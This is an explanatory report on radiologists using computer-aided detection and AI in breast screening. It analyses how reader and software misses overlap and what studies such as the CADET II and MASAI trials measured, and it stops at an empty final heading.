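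Earlier mammograms probably influenced many of the decisions. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier images available, compared with about half of all women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. A shadow that has not changed in three years is usually harmless, but the AI does not analyse earlier images. False marks may have contributed too. The overruled cases averaged 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers called the AI unreliable because it marked too many calcium deposits, and 12 called it unreliable when earlier images existed.

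Arbitrators may also be stricter with AI flags than with radiologists' flags. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes an analysis by Karin Dembrower and colleagues of ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women. The consensus panel recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI. Of the women recalled, 3.4% in the first group and 22% in the second had cancer. For every 1,000 women flagged, the panel found about five cancers from 142 recalls in the first group and about ten from 46 in the second. Readers in GEMINI similarly recalled 4% of the women flagged only by the AI and found cancer in 20% of those recalled.

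The gap suggests that the panel could have found more cancers by recalling more of the AI's cases, but it does not show how many cancers the rejected cases contained. The panel presumably recalled the most suspicious cases first, so fewer than 22% of the next ones would have been cancer. Dembrower and colleagues note that the lower recall rate may reflect signs that are less obvious to radiologists, rather than mistrust of AI. They planned to count the interval cancers among the rejected cases later.

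*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* gives some evidence on mistrust of AI. Second readers dismissed 13 correct marks, all made by the AI rather than a radiologist. Most were on small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. In six of the 13 cases the second reader did not know whether the first reader was human, so aversion to software cannot fully explain the dismissals. The researchers suggest that false marks elsewhere in the image may have overloaded the readers, or that some boxes were too large or too small to draw attention to the lesion. About 72% of the lesions the AI marked were harmless. Second readers dismissed 63% of the false marks on large calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses, so they were not rejecting false marks indiscriminately.

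### What acting on every mark would cost

Arbitrators who overruled the AI were usually right. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the AI recommended recall for 3,124 women without cancer who went to arbitration, and the arbitrators rejected 2,307 of these recalls. Including the 93 cancers, they turned down about 2,400 of the AI's recalls. Accepting them all would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%, and at most one in 26 of the extra women would have had cancer, compared with one in five of those the arbitrators did recall. The share diagnosed would have been lower still, because further tests would not have found all 93 cancers.

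Readers who act on more marks also recall more healthy women. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of which were the last negative screens of women who later had interval cancers. CAD raised the radiologists' sensitivity from 32.2% to 42.1% and their recall rate for women without cancer from 16.9% to 23.9%. The software marked 82% of the normal cases. Both recall rates are far higher than in routine screening.

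With current AI, the burden of following up flagged women depends on the score threshold. Martiniussen and colleagues estimate that if a programme treated the top tenth of scores as positive, about 93% of the flagged women would not have cancer. Offering every flagged woman extra imaging, such as MRI, might detect some cancers earlier, but it would heavily strain clinics and worry many healthy women.

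A reader who dismisses an AI mark on a spot with no visible sign of cancer may be making the best decision the image allows. Subelack and colleagues report that radiologists who re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss interval cancers saw no abnormality in 82 cases. But a forecast of combined sensitivity must still count a reasonable dismissal as a miss, because the cancer goes undetected.

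## How much each cause contributes: a worked example from mammography

The evidence for the three losses has so far come from separate experiments, each with its own readers, software and cancers. To add the losses up, researchers need one set of mammograms for which they know which cancers readers find alone, which the software marks, and which readers find with its help. A group at City University in London, including Strigini, collected such data in the early 2000s for R2 ImageChecker, a CAD system that a British trial was then evaluating. The study was small and its two groups of readers were not well matched, but it gives a rough estimate of each loss.

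### Two miss rates in place of one

The equation Strigini and colleagues proposed in place of independence uses two miss rates for the reader. P(miss | AI right) is the rate on cancers the AI marked, and P(miss | AI wrong) is the rate on cancers it did not mark, even if it marked something else in the breast. Both rates are for a reader using the AI, so they already include any influence the marks have.

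Let P(AI wrong) be the share of cancers the AI fails to mark, and t the second miss rate minus the first. The pair's overall miss rate is then

P(miss) = P(miss | AI right) + P(AI wrong) × t

Improving the AI shrinks only the last term. Even if the AI marked every cancer, the reader and AI together would still miss a fraction P(miss | AI right) of cancers, because the reader decides whom to recall.

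In the invented example of Strigini and colleagues, t explains why better software helped much more on difficult cancers than on easy ones. The reader misses 14% of easy cancers when the software is right and 18% when it is wrong, so t is only 4 points. For difficult cancers, the reader misses 40% when the software is right and 90% when it is wrong, so t is 50 points. Even perfect software would lower total misses only from 18.9% to 16.6%, and the remaining misses depend on the reader.

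This floor holds only if the reader's two rates stay the same as the software improves. Strigini and colleagues warned that readers might become less attentive if they noticed the improvement, although cancers are so rare in screening that readers might not notice a modest change in the software's misses. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which a more capable AI can make the human-AI team less accurate. The floor could also rise because the cancers that better software newly marks will tend to be harder ones, and readers may dismiss more of those marks.

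A large t does not prove that the software influences the reader. Strigini and colleagues pointed out that t will also be large if a group of cases mixes easy cancers, which both the reader and the software find, with hard ones, which both miss. Telling the two explanations apart requires having readers look at the same cancers without the software's marks.

### Twenty readers with CAD and nineteen without

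The British trial had included only about 16 cancers that CAD missed, too few to estimate P(miss | AI wrong) well. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. CAD had marked the cancer in only ten of the 30. In eleven it had marked only other places, and in nine it had placed no marks. They kept the set similar to those in the trial in other ways so that readers would behave as they had before.

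Twenty readers from the trial read the set once, with CAD. Their sensitivity was only about 52%. The researchers could not tell whether CAD had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to detect, so they asked 19 other readers to read the same cases without CAD.

| Cases | Recalled without CAD | Recalled with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers that CAD marked | 90% | 81% |
| 11 cancers where CAD marked only other places | 66% | 53% |
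| 9 cancers with no mark on the images | 46% | 21% |
| 12 healthy women with marks | 13% | 8% |
| 18 healthy women without marks | 12% | 6% |

The readers without CAD missed 10% of the cancers that CAD marked and 43% of those it missed, so t was 33 points even though they never saw its output. The readers with CAD missed 19% and 61%, respectively.

### Dividing the shortfall

Weighting the three groups of cancers by their size gives a sensitivity of 68.0% without CAD and 52.7% with it. The software's own sensitivity on this set was 10 out of 30, or 33.3%. The independent-detection estimate is therefore

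1 − 0.320 × 0.667 = 78.7%

The overlap estimate counts all ten marked cancers as found and adds those the unaided readers found among the other 20. On average, they recalled 7.3 of the eleven with marks elsewhere and 4.1 of the nine without marks. The total is 21.4 of 30, or 71.3%.

The 7.3-point difference between the two estimates is the loss from shared difficulty. It would exist even if the software did not change how anyone reads.

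The next loss comes from the ten marked cancers. The overlap estimate counts all of them as found, but readers with CAD recalled only 8.1 on average. The missing 1.9 cancers lower sensitivity by 6.3 percentage points. About half of this loss is the one cancer that unaided readers had missed and the marks should have helped them recover. The other half arises because readers recalled fewer of the ten with CAD than without it. "Correct marks not acted on" fairly describes the whole loss, but the ignored marks that Nishikawa and colleagues counted correspond only to the first half.

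The rest of the shortfall comes from the 20 cancers CAD missed. With CAD, readers recalled 1.4 fewer of the 11 cancers with marks elsewhere and 2.3 fewer of the 9 with no marks than without it, which together lowered sensitivity by 12.3 percentage points.

The total shortfall from the independent-detection estimate is 26 points, of which 7.3 come from shared difficulty, 6.3 from correct CAD marks that readers did not act on, and 12.3 from extra reader misses on cancers that CAD also missed. The last two losses concern different cancers, so they do not overlap. Readers using CAD were about 15 points less sensitive than readers alone, and four fifths of that drop was on cancers CAD had missed.

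### How much of the fall did CAD cause?

The 12.3-point figure is the weakest in the division because it assumes that the 20 readers with CAD would have done as well as the other 19 if they had worked without it. Alberdi and colleagues designed the second part of the study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers at random. They judged the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications, but the group with CAD had twelve radiologists, seven radiographers specially trained to read mammograms and one breast clinician, while the group without it had six, seven and six.

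The readers with CAD also recalled fewer healthy women. The odds of recall are the number of readings that ended in recall divided by the number that did not. For the cancers CAD marked, the odds with CAD were 0.47 times the odds without it. The ratio was 0.58 for cancers with marks elsewhere, 0.58 for healthy women with marks, and 0.47 for healthy women without marks. It was noticeably lower, at 0.31, only for cancers with no mark.

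This looks a lot like one group of readers being stricter than the other about everything. If that explains the halving, recall of the nine cancers without marks would have fallen from 46% to about 30% regardless of CAD, but it fell to 21%. The remaining nine-point drop on those nine cancers comes to about 3 points of overall sensitivity, and there would be no extra loss on the eleven cancers with marks elsewhere.

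CAD could instead have made the readers stricter about recalling women. In *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009), the City group describes how a reader who would recall a woman for a moderately suspicious sign when working alone may wait for the software's opinion before doing so. But in the trial, the same readers recalled 18.2% of healthy women with CAD and 18.3% without it, so CAD did not make them stricter overall. However, the 2004 set gave readers more reassurance, since 27 of its 60 cases had no mark, compared with at most 13 in any set of 60 in the trial. A plausible range for the loss caused by CAD's misses in this set is therefore about 3 to 12 points.

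The researchers concluded that six of the 30 cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram, after six of the most experienced readers from the second group looked at all 30 again knowing where each one was. CAD had placed no marks on four of these six cases and had marked other areas on the other two. Leaving out the six raises average sensitivity to 73% without CAD and 61% with it, and the difference is still statistically significant. For the remaining 24 cancers, about 7 points of the shortfall come from shared difficulty, 8 from correct marks that readers did not act on and 9 from extra misses.

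The label "undetectable" is doubtful. The published percentages imply that unaided readers recalled the six women in a little under half of readings, far more often than they recalled healthy women. Either these cancers left some trace, or readers recalled the women because of something else on the images. Readers with CAD recalled the six women in about a fifth of readings.

The researchers had deliberately chosen twice as many CAD misses as CAD hits and did not tell the readers, who knew from the trial that the tool was sensitive. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. Readers who had used the system on such cases for longer might have learned to trust it less. But a real screening programme gives them very few chances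 to learn this, because almost every unmarked mammogram belongs to a healthy woman.

The fall from 90% to 81% on the marked cancers was not statistically significant and could be due to chance or to the same difference between the groups. If readers with CAD had recalled 90% of these cancers, the loss from correct marks would be 3.3 points instead of 6.3.

### A CAD system that marks 70% of cancers

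We can learn little directly about a clinic from a set in which the software misses two thirds of the cancers, but we can use the conditional rates to estimate the total miss rate for a different mix of cancers. Strigini and colleagues proposed this use for their model. In their invented example, the same conditional rates give a total miss rate of 23.5% in a trial where a fifth of the cancers are difficult and 18.9% in a clinic where a tenth are.

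The calculation for a CAD system that marks 70% of cancers uses the rates measured in 2004 and changes only the weights. Readers recalled 57% of the cancers CAD missed when reading without CAD and 38.6% when reading with it.

- Readers without CAD: 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.57 = 80%
- Independent-detection estimate: 1 − 0.20 × 0.30 = 94%
- Overlap estimate: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.57 = 87%
- Readers with CAD: 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.386 = 68%

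The shortfall is still about 26 points, but its parts have changed. Shared difficulty accounts for 7 points, correct marks not acted on for 13, and extra misses for 5.5. The largest part is now a fall that is not statistically significant, because marked cancers now make up most of the total. If readers recall marked cancers as often with CAD as without it, combined sensitivity is 75% and the shortfall is 19 points.

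Reweighting assumes that the ten marked cancers resemble all the cancers a better CAD system would mark, and that readers respond to a mark or a missing mark in the same way however accurate the system is overall. It also keeps the proportion of misses with no marks at all, which was higher in the 2004 set than in the trial. This matters less because the fall was similar in the two groups of misses, so a different mix would change the result by only about a point.

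### The same division in a randomised trial

The original trial provides a check on this forecast. Fifty readers each read 180 cases, 60 of them with cancer, once with CAD and once without, in random order. The trial used the same version of the software, which marked 45 of the 60 cancer cases. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reports enough of the trial's counts to do the same division.

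Without CAD, the readers made 2,994 decisions on cancers and got 741 wrong. Of these wrong decisions, 314 were on cancers that CAD had marked. Acting on every mark would have raised the readers' sensitivity by 10.5 points, from 75.3% to 85.7%. Their actual sensitivity with CAD was 75.8%.

| | 2004 set | 2004 rates with 70% marked | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers CAD marked | 33% | 70% | 75% |
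| Readers without CAD | 68.0% | 80.1% | 75.3% |
| Independent-detection estimate | 78.7% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| Overlap estimate | 71.3% | 87.1% | 85.7% |
| Readers with CAD | 52.7% | 68.3% | 75.8% |
| Loss from shared difficulty | 7.3 points | 6.9 points | 8.1 points |
| Loss from correct marks not acted on | 6.3 points | 13.3 points | 9.3 points |
| Loss from extra misses where CAD failed | 12.3 points | 5.5 points | 0.6 points |

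Applying the 2004 rates to a system that marks 75% of cancers would give a fall in sensitivity of about 11 points, but the trial found a gain of half a point. The trial's readers were their own controls, so its figure for extra misses deserves more weight than the 2004 figure. Of the cancers CAD failed to mark, they missed 59.4% with its output and 57.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

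Shared difficulty is the most stable of the three causes, contributing 7 to 8 points in every column. The trial data give a correlation of 0.43 between the software's misses and those of unaided readers.

The loss from extra misses varies most, from less than one point to twelve, perhaps partly because the two sets contained different kinds of CAD misses. In the trial, 43% of unaided readings found the cancers CAD missed, compared with 57% in 2004, so readers in the trial had less sensitivity to lose. Taib and colleagues, whose test set also contained an unusual number of AI misses, found a loss close to the 2004 figure. Sensitivity fell 32 points on the 14 of 40 cancers that AI missed, which lowers overall sensitivity by 11 points, though this estimate relies on medians and on sessions held in a fixed order.

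The trial's 9.3 points for correct marks not acted on don't show how often readers changed their decisions. Alberdi and colleagues compared each reader's decisions on the same cancer with and without CAD. On cancers CAD had marked, 147 decisions changed from wrong to right with CAD, and 113 changed from right to wrong. On cancers it had missed, 73 improved and 89 got worse. Altogether, readers reversed themselves on about 14% of the cancers. Some of these reversals would happen whenever a radiologist reads the same mammogram twice, so the effect of CAD on the marked cancers is the difference between 147 and 113. That is 34 decisions, about a tenth of the 314 misses that correct marks could have prevented.

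The City group concluded that CAD helped readers on some cancers and hurt them on others, and that the two effects happened to cancel out. The balance of improved and worsened decisions depended on whether CAD was right (p = 0.027). But the test treated the decisions as independent, although they all came from the same 50 readers and 60 cancers, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

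The clearest effect was on healthy women, whose false recall rate fell from 15.5% to 9.7% when CAD placed no mark. In about a month of observation, some readers were also seen treating a missing mark as a reason not to recall, although they had been told to use marks only to direct attention. This habit is useful with healthy women and does no harm on most screening days. The City researchers found no evidence in these studies that readers had searched less carefully, which fits the modern eye-tracking results, where a change of judgement seemed a better explanation than a shorter search.

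### Recalling the right woman for the wrong spot

All these figures count a cancer as found if the reader recalled the woman. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, compared the suspicious areas that readers had drawn on the trial's paper forms with the locations of the cancers. They left out the 14 cancers that every reader had recalled both with and without CAD, and one for which the records were lost.

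In about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer, the reader had not identified the cancer as the suspicious spot. There were 196 such recalls with CAD and 196 without. Only 78 of them came from the same reader and the same cancer in both sessions, so the matching totals are something of a coincidence. When a reader recalls a woman with cancer because of a harmless spot, further tests might or might not find the cancer. Alberdi and colleagues also warned that the 13.5% depends on their rule for deciding whether a reader had identified the cancer.

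Recalling a woman with cancer because of an unrelated finding makes it harder to divide the shortfall among its causes. Such recalls raise the measured sensitivity of unaided readers, particularly on cancers that are hard to see, and can make a false mark look helpful. If a CAD mark on a harmless shadow prompts a reader to recall a woman whose cancer is elsewhere, the trial counts a success for the reader and a miss for CAD.

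Looking at individual signs of malignancy gives a cleaner test. The 45 cancers showed 82 signs, and CAD had correctly marked 48 of them. Readers with CAD were 2.0 percentage points more likely than readers without it to rate a marked sign as suspicious, and 3.7 points less likely to rate one of the 34 unmarked signs as suspicious. Both changes were statistically significant. Averaged over all 82 signs, they nearly cancel, leaving a fall of 0.4 points.

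This supports the idea that missing marks do harm, but suggests that the harm in the trial was small. The fall of 3.7 points per sign is about a fifth of the 18-point fall per cancer in the 2004 comparison. The two are not directly comparable, because one woman's cancer often produced several signs, and a reader needed to spot only one to recall her for the right reason.

False marks had a larger effect on readers than correct ones. In women with cancer, a false mark made readers 4.9 points more likely to rate the harmless spot as suspicious, compared with 2.8 points for a correct mark on a cancer. Alberdi and colleagues concluded that readers had noticed the marks but had trouble telling the correct ones from the false ones.

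### Weaker and stronger readers

An average over 50 readers can also hide opposite effects on different people. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the trial by the skill of the reader and the difficulty of the cancer. They measured skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for someone who recalls women at random and 1 for someone who is never wrong. Without CAD, the readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. They measured a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD.

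They fitted a statistical model of how the chance of recall depends on reader skill and cancer difficulty, with and without CAD, and used the results to divide the readers and cancers into groups. On 45 relatively easy cancers, the 44 less skilled readers gained 1.6 points of sensitivity from CAD (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). On 15 difficult cancers, the six most skilled readers lost 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). That is about 32 more correct recalls in 1,977 readings for the first group and 13 fewer in 89 for the second.

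In the model of Strigini and colleagues, strong readers lose more by deferring to CAD because they find more of the difficult cancers on their own, 40% compared with 29% for the other readers. CAD marked only 27% of the difficult cancers, compared with 82% of the easy ones. (These percentages imply 41 marked cancers, but the paper gives 45 elsewhere.)

The size of the loss is uncertain. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing where the model showed gains and losses, then measured those gains and losses in the same data, which tends to exaggerate both. The six best readers also ranked highest partly because of luck in the session without CAD, so they would probably have done somewhat worse in another session, with or without CAD. The researchers thought this bias unimportant because skill and sensitivity were not significantly correlated, but the p-value was 0.08, which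 gives little reassurance.

The 2008 analysis is less prone to this problem because it measured each reader's skill over both sessions. It too found that correct marks helped the less skilled majority, cutting their miss rate by up to 10 percentage points on cancers of moderate difficulty. For the most skilled 10 to 20% of readers, correct marks seemed to increase misses on such cancers. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that marks may distract these readers, or that they may have learned from seeing so many false marks to treat a mark on a doubtful spot as a sign that the spot is harmless.

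Skill in this sense differs from experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were ratings for the examination instead of marks on a spot, and the two groups did about equally well without a wrong suggestion, so the very experienced radiologists had no extra detections to lose. Their accuracy fell less than that of the inexperienced group, but it still fell by about 37 percentage points.

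## Expected and measured gains in screening practice

In a reading experiment, researchers can collect readings of the same mammograms with and without AI and see which cancers each reading missed. A screening clinic reads each mammogram once, and only a few women in every 1,000 have cancer. To measure a gain there, researchers must choose what to compare the aided reading with, and some common comparisons cannot reveal a loss.

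### Comparisons that can show only additions

The easiest comparison uses one reader in one sitting. The reader records a decision before turning on the AI marks, then records any change afterwards. The gain is the number of cancers the reader recalls only after seeing the marks. The usual protocol lets the reader add a recall at that point but not withdraw one, so the measured gain can never be negative.

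Robert Nishikawa, who had studied how often radiologists ignore correct marks, described a further problem in a talk reported by AuntMinnie (2011). Radiologists who know the software will give them another chance may take only a cursory first look. The study's measure of their unaided performance then comes from that weaker look.

Suppose a radiologist working without software finds 80 of 100 cancers. When she knows the software will mark the images, she finds 72 on her first look, and the marks lead her to seven more. A study comparing her results before and after she sees the marks would report a rise from 72 to 79, a gain of nearly 10%, although she found one fewer cancer than she would have found without the software.

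Nishikawa also described the opposite bias. Radiologists in a study may read more carefully than usual at first because they don't want colleagues to see how many cancers the software caught for them. He thought one could not tell from the literature which bias was stronger. He admired the safeguard that Fiona Gilbert and colleagues used in a British trial. Readers knew that the software's output would never appear in a small share of cases, so they had to search every mammogram as if they would get no help.

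Most early evidence for CAD came from one-sitting studies like these. Freer and Ulissey (2001) reported that CAD increased the number of cancers detected by 19.5% among 12,860 women in Texas and raised the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7%. According to CancerNetwork, Freer said that no other new method had raised the clinic's detection rate by 20% at one time. At Nishikawa's figure of five cancers per 1,000 women, a gain of that size in this study would be only about ten cancers.

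The gain was smaller in a larger American study, *Screening mammograms* (2006). Radiologists found 105 cancers in 21,349 mammograms before they saw the CAD marks and eight more afterwards, an increase of 7.6%. CAD marked 86 of the 113 cancers. The reported share of 92.9% for radiologists alone is not comparable with sensitivities from studies with follow-up, because the 113 include only detected cancers.

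Nishikawa pooled seven such studies and found that CAD raised detection by 9.3% and recalls by 12.4%. He considered the benefit modest but real. However, the calculation relies on initial readings by readers who mostly knew they would see the CAD marks afterward.

### Comparisons that can reveal a loss

To detect a loss, researchers need unaided readings by people who were not expecting marks. There are several ways to get these readings, and each has a weakness.

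| Comparison | Unaided side | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate readings of the same cases | Decisions made with no software in use | Often few cancers, and readers know it is a test |
| Before and after a clinic adopts the software | The clinic's earlier results | Patients, staff and equipment change too |
| Clinics or mammograms with and without the software | Results from the same period | Clinics that adopt it may differ from the rest |
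| Randomised trial | Women assigned to ordinary reading | Needs very large numbers, and tests a whole arrangement at once |

Comparisons before and after adoption can also miss a lasting benefit, because the detection rate may rise only temporarily. Nishikawa explained this with a simple model. Suppose 100 new cancers appear each year, and radiologists find 80 at once and the other 20 a year later. They then find 100 cancers every year, 80 new and 20 old. In the first year with CAD they miss only 10 of the new ones, so they find 90 new and 20 old, or 110. From the second year on they find 90 new and 10 old, so the total returns to 100, even though 10 women a year still get an earlier diagnosis because of CAD.

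Nishikawa wanted researchers to ignore detection rates from before-and-after studies of CAD and look at the size and stage of the tumours instead. He calculated that the large studies of this kind showed an average gain of less than 2%. His model assumes that radiologists find every missed cancer at the next screen. If CAD also caught cancers that would otherwise have surfaced between screens, the detection rate would stay higher and interval cancers would fall.

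Levman (2013) argues in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer from Clinical Mammographic Screening* that sensitivity can mislead in a similar way. In the paper's example, a centre finds 800 cancers a year by screening, and another 200 women receive a diagnosis after a negative mammogram. Its measured sensitivity is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. CAD then finds 100 more cancers that a later screen would have caught anyway. Sensitivity rises by 1.8 points to 81.8% (900 out of 1,100), even though the centre found 12.5% more cancers.

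The 80% is too high because it leaves out the 100 cancers that were already present in earlier years but were not counted as misses. Including them lowers sensitivity to 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%, and the gain becomes nine points. Levman concluded that this flaw substantially affected two of the best-known negative studies of CAD, both by Joshua Fenton and colleagues.

Levman overstates how safe the one-sitting studies are as an alternative. These studies avoid the counting problem because each reader's two decisions concern the same mammogram, but a hurried first look inflates the gains they measure.

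### CAD in American clinics

Fenton's first study, published in 2007, covered 43 mammography facilities in three American states, seven of which adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could easily be chance, and specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Biopsies increased by about a fifth. The detection rate hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. The seven facilities recorded only 156 cancers after adopting CAD, so the study could have missed a moderate gain or loss.

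*CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) describes the second, much larger study, which covered 1.6 million mammograms from 90 facilities, 25 of which had adopted CAD. At those 25, cancers found fell from 3.6 to 3.2 per 1,000 mammograms, and false positives rose from about 8% to 9%.

Nishikawa's model can explain why a detection rate fails to rise after the first year, but in the model the rate never drops below its starting level. The fall in Fenton's data must therefore have another cause. The facilities may have screened women at lower risk in the later years, or readers may have found fewer cancers with CAD than they would have without it. A before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

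The study also measured the outcomes Nishikawa preferred, and they did not improve. The average invasive tumour measured 18.6 mm before CAD and 19.4 mm after it. The share of invasive cancers at stage 1 went from 60% to 58%, and the share that had not reached the lymph nodes went from 73% to 74%.

Levman saw a benefit elsewhere in Fenton's results. Facilities with CAD found more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, and fewer invasive cancers, which could mean that CAD was helping to diagnose cancers earlier. But in the second study, in situ cancers rose by only about 0.1 per 1,000 while invasive cancers fell by 0.5, so earlier diagnosis of the same cancers would explain only a small part of the drop. CAD is also good at spotting calcium deposits, a common sign of in situ cancer, and some in situ cancers would never have become dangerous.

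Both of Fenton's studies covered years when many clinics were new to CAD and still used film. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Lehman, Wellman, Buist and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity, specificity and the overall detection rate did not differ, though radiologists using CAD again found more ductal carcinoma in situ. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute reported in *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) that the study included 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, and warned that CAD "may miss cancers".

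Fenton suggested to Yee that radiologists in ordinary practice may not use CAD as strictly as those who follow a study protocol. This fits the finding from City University's British work that some readers took a missing mark as a reason not to recall. The one-sitting protocol prevents this because the reader has to commit to a decision before any marks appear.

### The trial in which CAD did well

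Gilbert's CADET II trial is the best evidence for CAD. AuntMinnie (2008) reports that 28,723 women had their mammograms read both by two readers, the standard British practice, and by a single reader with CAD. The single reader with CAD found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.06 for the two readers. The recall rate was about half a percentage point higher for single reading with CAD.

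The design could have shown a loss because different people did the two readings. The withheld cases also kept readers from relying on marks appearing. The two arrangements together found 227 cancers, or 8.0 per 1,000, which implies that each found roughly 27 that the other missed, although they performed equally well on average. The trial did not count cancers that both missed, because follow-up was incomplete.

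CADET II conflicts with the American results less than it seems to, because it made a different comparison. Fenton and Lehman compared one reader using CAD with one reader working alone, while Gilbert compared one reader using CAD with two readers. The trial team reports that a second reader adds 4% to 14% to the number of cancers found. If CAD matched a second reader, its gain was in the same range, which is close to Nishikawa's pooled figure. The trial therefore suggests that CAD could help trained readers who expected no help, although American radiologists using it in daily work did not show the same benefit.

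| Study | What it compared | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freer and Ulissey | Same reader before and after seeing marks | 19.5% more | Recalls 6.5% to 7.7% |
| *Screening mammograms* | Same reader before and after seeing marks | 7.6% more | Recalls rose to 10.8% |
| Fenton's 2007 study | Clinics before and after adopting CAD | 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 | Specificity 90.2% to 87.2% |
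| Fenton's 2011 study | Clinics before and after adopting CAD | 3.6 to 3.2 per 1,000 | False positives 8% to 9% |
| Lehman and colleagues | Mammograms read with and without CAD | No difference | No difference |
| Gilbert's CADET II | One reader with CAD against two readers | 7.02 against 7.06 per 1,000 | Recalls half a point higher |

### MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial used the strongest of these designs to test a modern AI system, randomly assigning nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

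The drop in interval cancers in MASAI was 12%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% drop.

Sensitivity improved with AI (p = 0.031), but the number of interval cancers hardly changed. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Given the reported sensitivities, screening must have found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, which agrees with the 29% increase in detection reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers.

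The AI group had about 65 more cancers than the ordinary group, although random assignment should have given both nearly the same number. Chance could account for some of the difference. Other cancers were probably present but undetected in the ordinary group, and the next screening round will find them. This is the problem Levman described, occurring in a modern trial. If the ordinary group had all 65 and missed them, its sensitivity was 62% rather than 73.8%, and AI support added 18 percentage points rather than seven. But some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, and finding those is no benefit. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, which suggests that most of the extra cancers were not the mildest kind.

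Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to about 77% by the more cautious estimate, which counts only the 11 interval cancers that AI support seems to have prevented.

The AI group also had fewer dangerous interval cancers. In that group, 75 were invasive, against 89 in the control group; 38 were larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced, against 48; and 43 were not luminal A, the slowest-growing subtype, against 59. Each difference is small enough to be due to chance, and Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive.

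### What the Swedish projection had promised

Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, had earlier run another version of the same AI, Transpara, on the last negative mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* estimates how many of these cancers AI might have caught. Lång and colleagues used stricter criteria than most, counting a cancer only if the software gave the examination its highest score and marked the right place, and if two radiologists looking back could see at least faint signs of it.

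Of the 429 cancers, 143 had the top score, 96 of those were visible in hindsight, and the software had marked 83 of the 96 in the right place. Those 83 cancers are 19.3% of the total, which is the projected reduction. It falls to 4.7% at the strictest threshold. Lång and colleagues warned that readers do not always recall a woman whose cancer the software has marked, and that further tests do not always find a cancer with only faint signs.

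The number of cancers counted as visible depends on the reviewers. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, four Norwegian radiologists reviewed 120 interval cancers that the software had given its top score. The software had marked the right place in 93 of them, but only 25 (21% of the 120) were also clear enough in hindsight that screening might have caught them. In the Swedish data the corresponding share was 58%. If the Norwegian share applied to the 143 Swedish cancers, the projected reduction would be about 7% instead of 19%.

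The 12% measured in MASAI lies within the range of the Swedish projections, and its confidence interval includes all of them. But Lång and colleagues asked what AI could add to two readers, whereas in MASAI it also replaced the second reader for about 90% of women. The 12% is therefore the gain that remained after AI had made up for the loss of that reader, so adding AI to full double reading might have prevented more.

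The radiologists in MASAI also had to keep to a normal recall rate. The 19.3% projection assumes a recall for every visible, correctly marked cancer in the top tenth of examinations, but recalling that whole tenth would mean recalling 10% of women. In the trial, the radiologists chose whom to recall and sent no more healthy women for tests than with double reading. A 12% reduction at that recall rate is a good result.

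The radiologists knew the score when they read, so the trial measured the combined effect of the software, the triage and the readers' response, and cannot show how much each contributed. If readers missed some cancers in women with low scores, the 12% already includes those losses, and gains elsewhere outweighed them.

### Projections and results side by side

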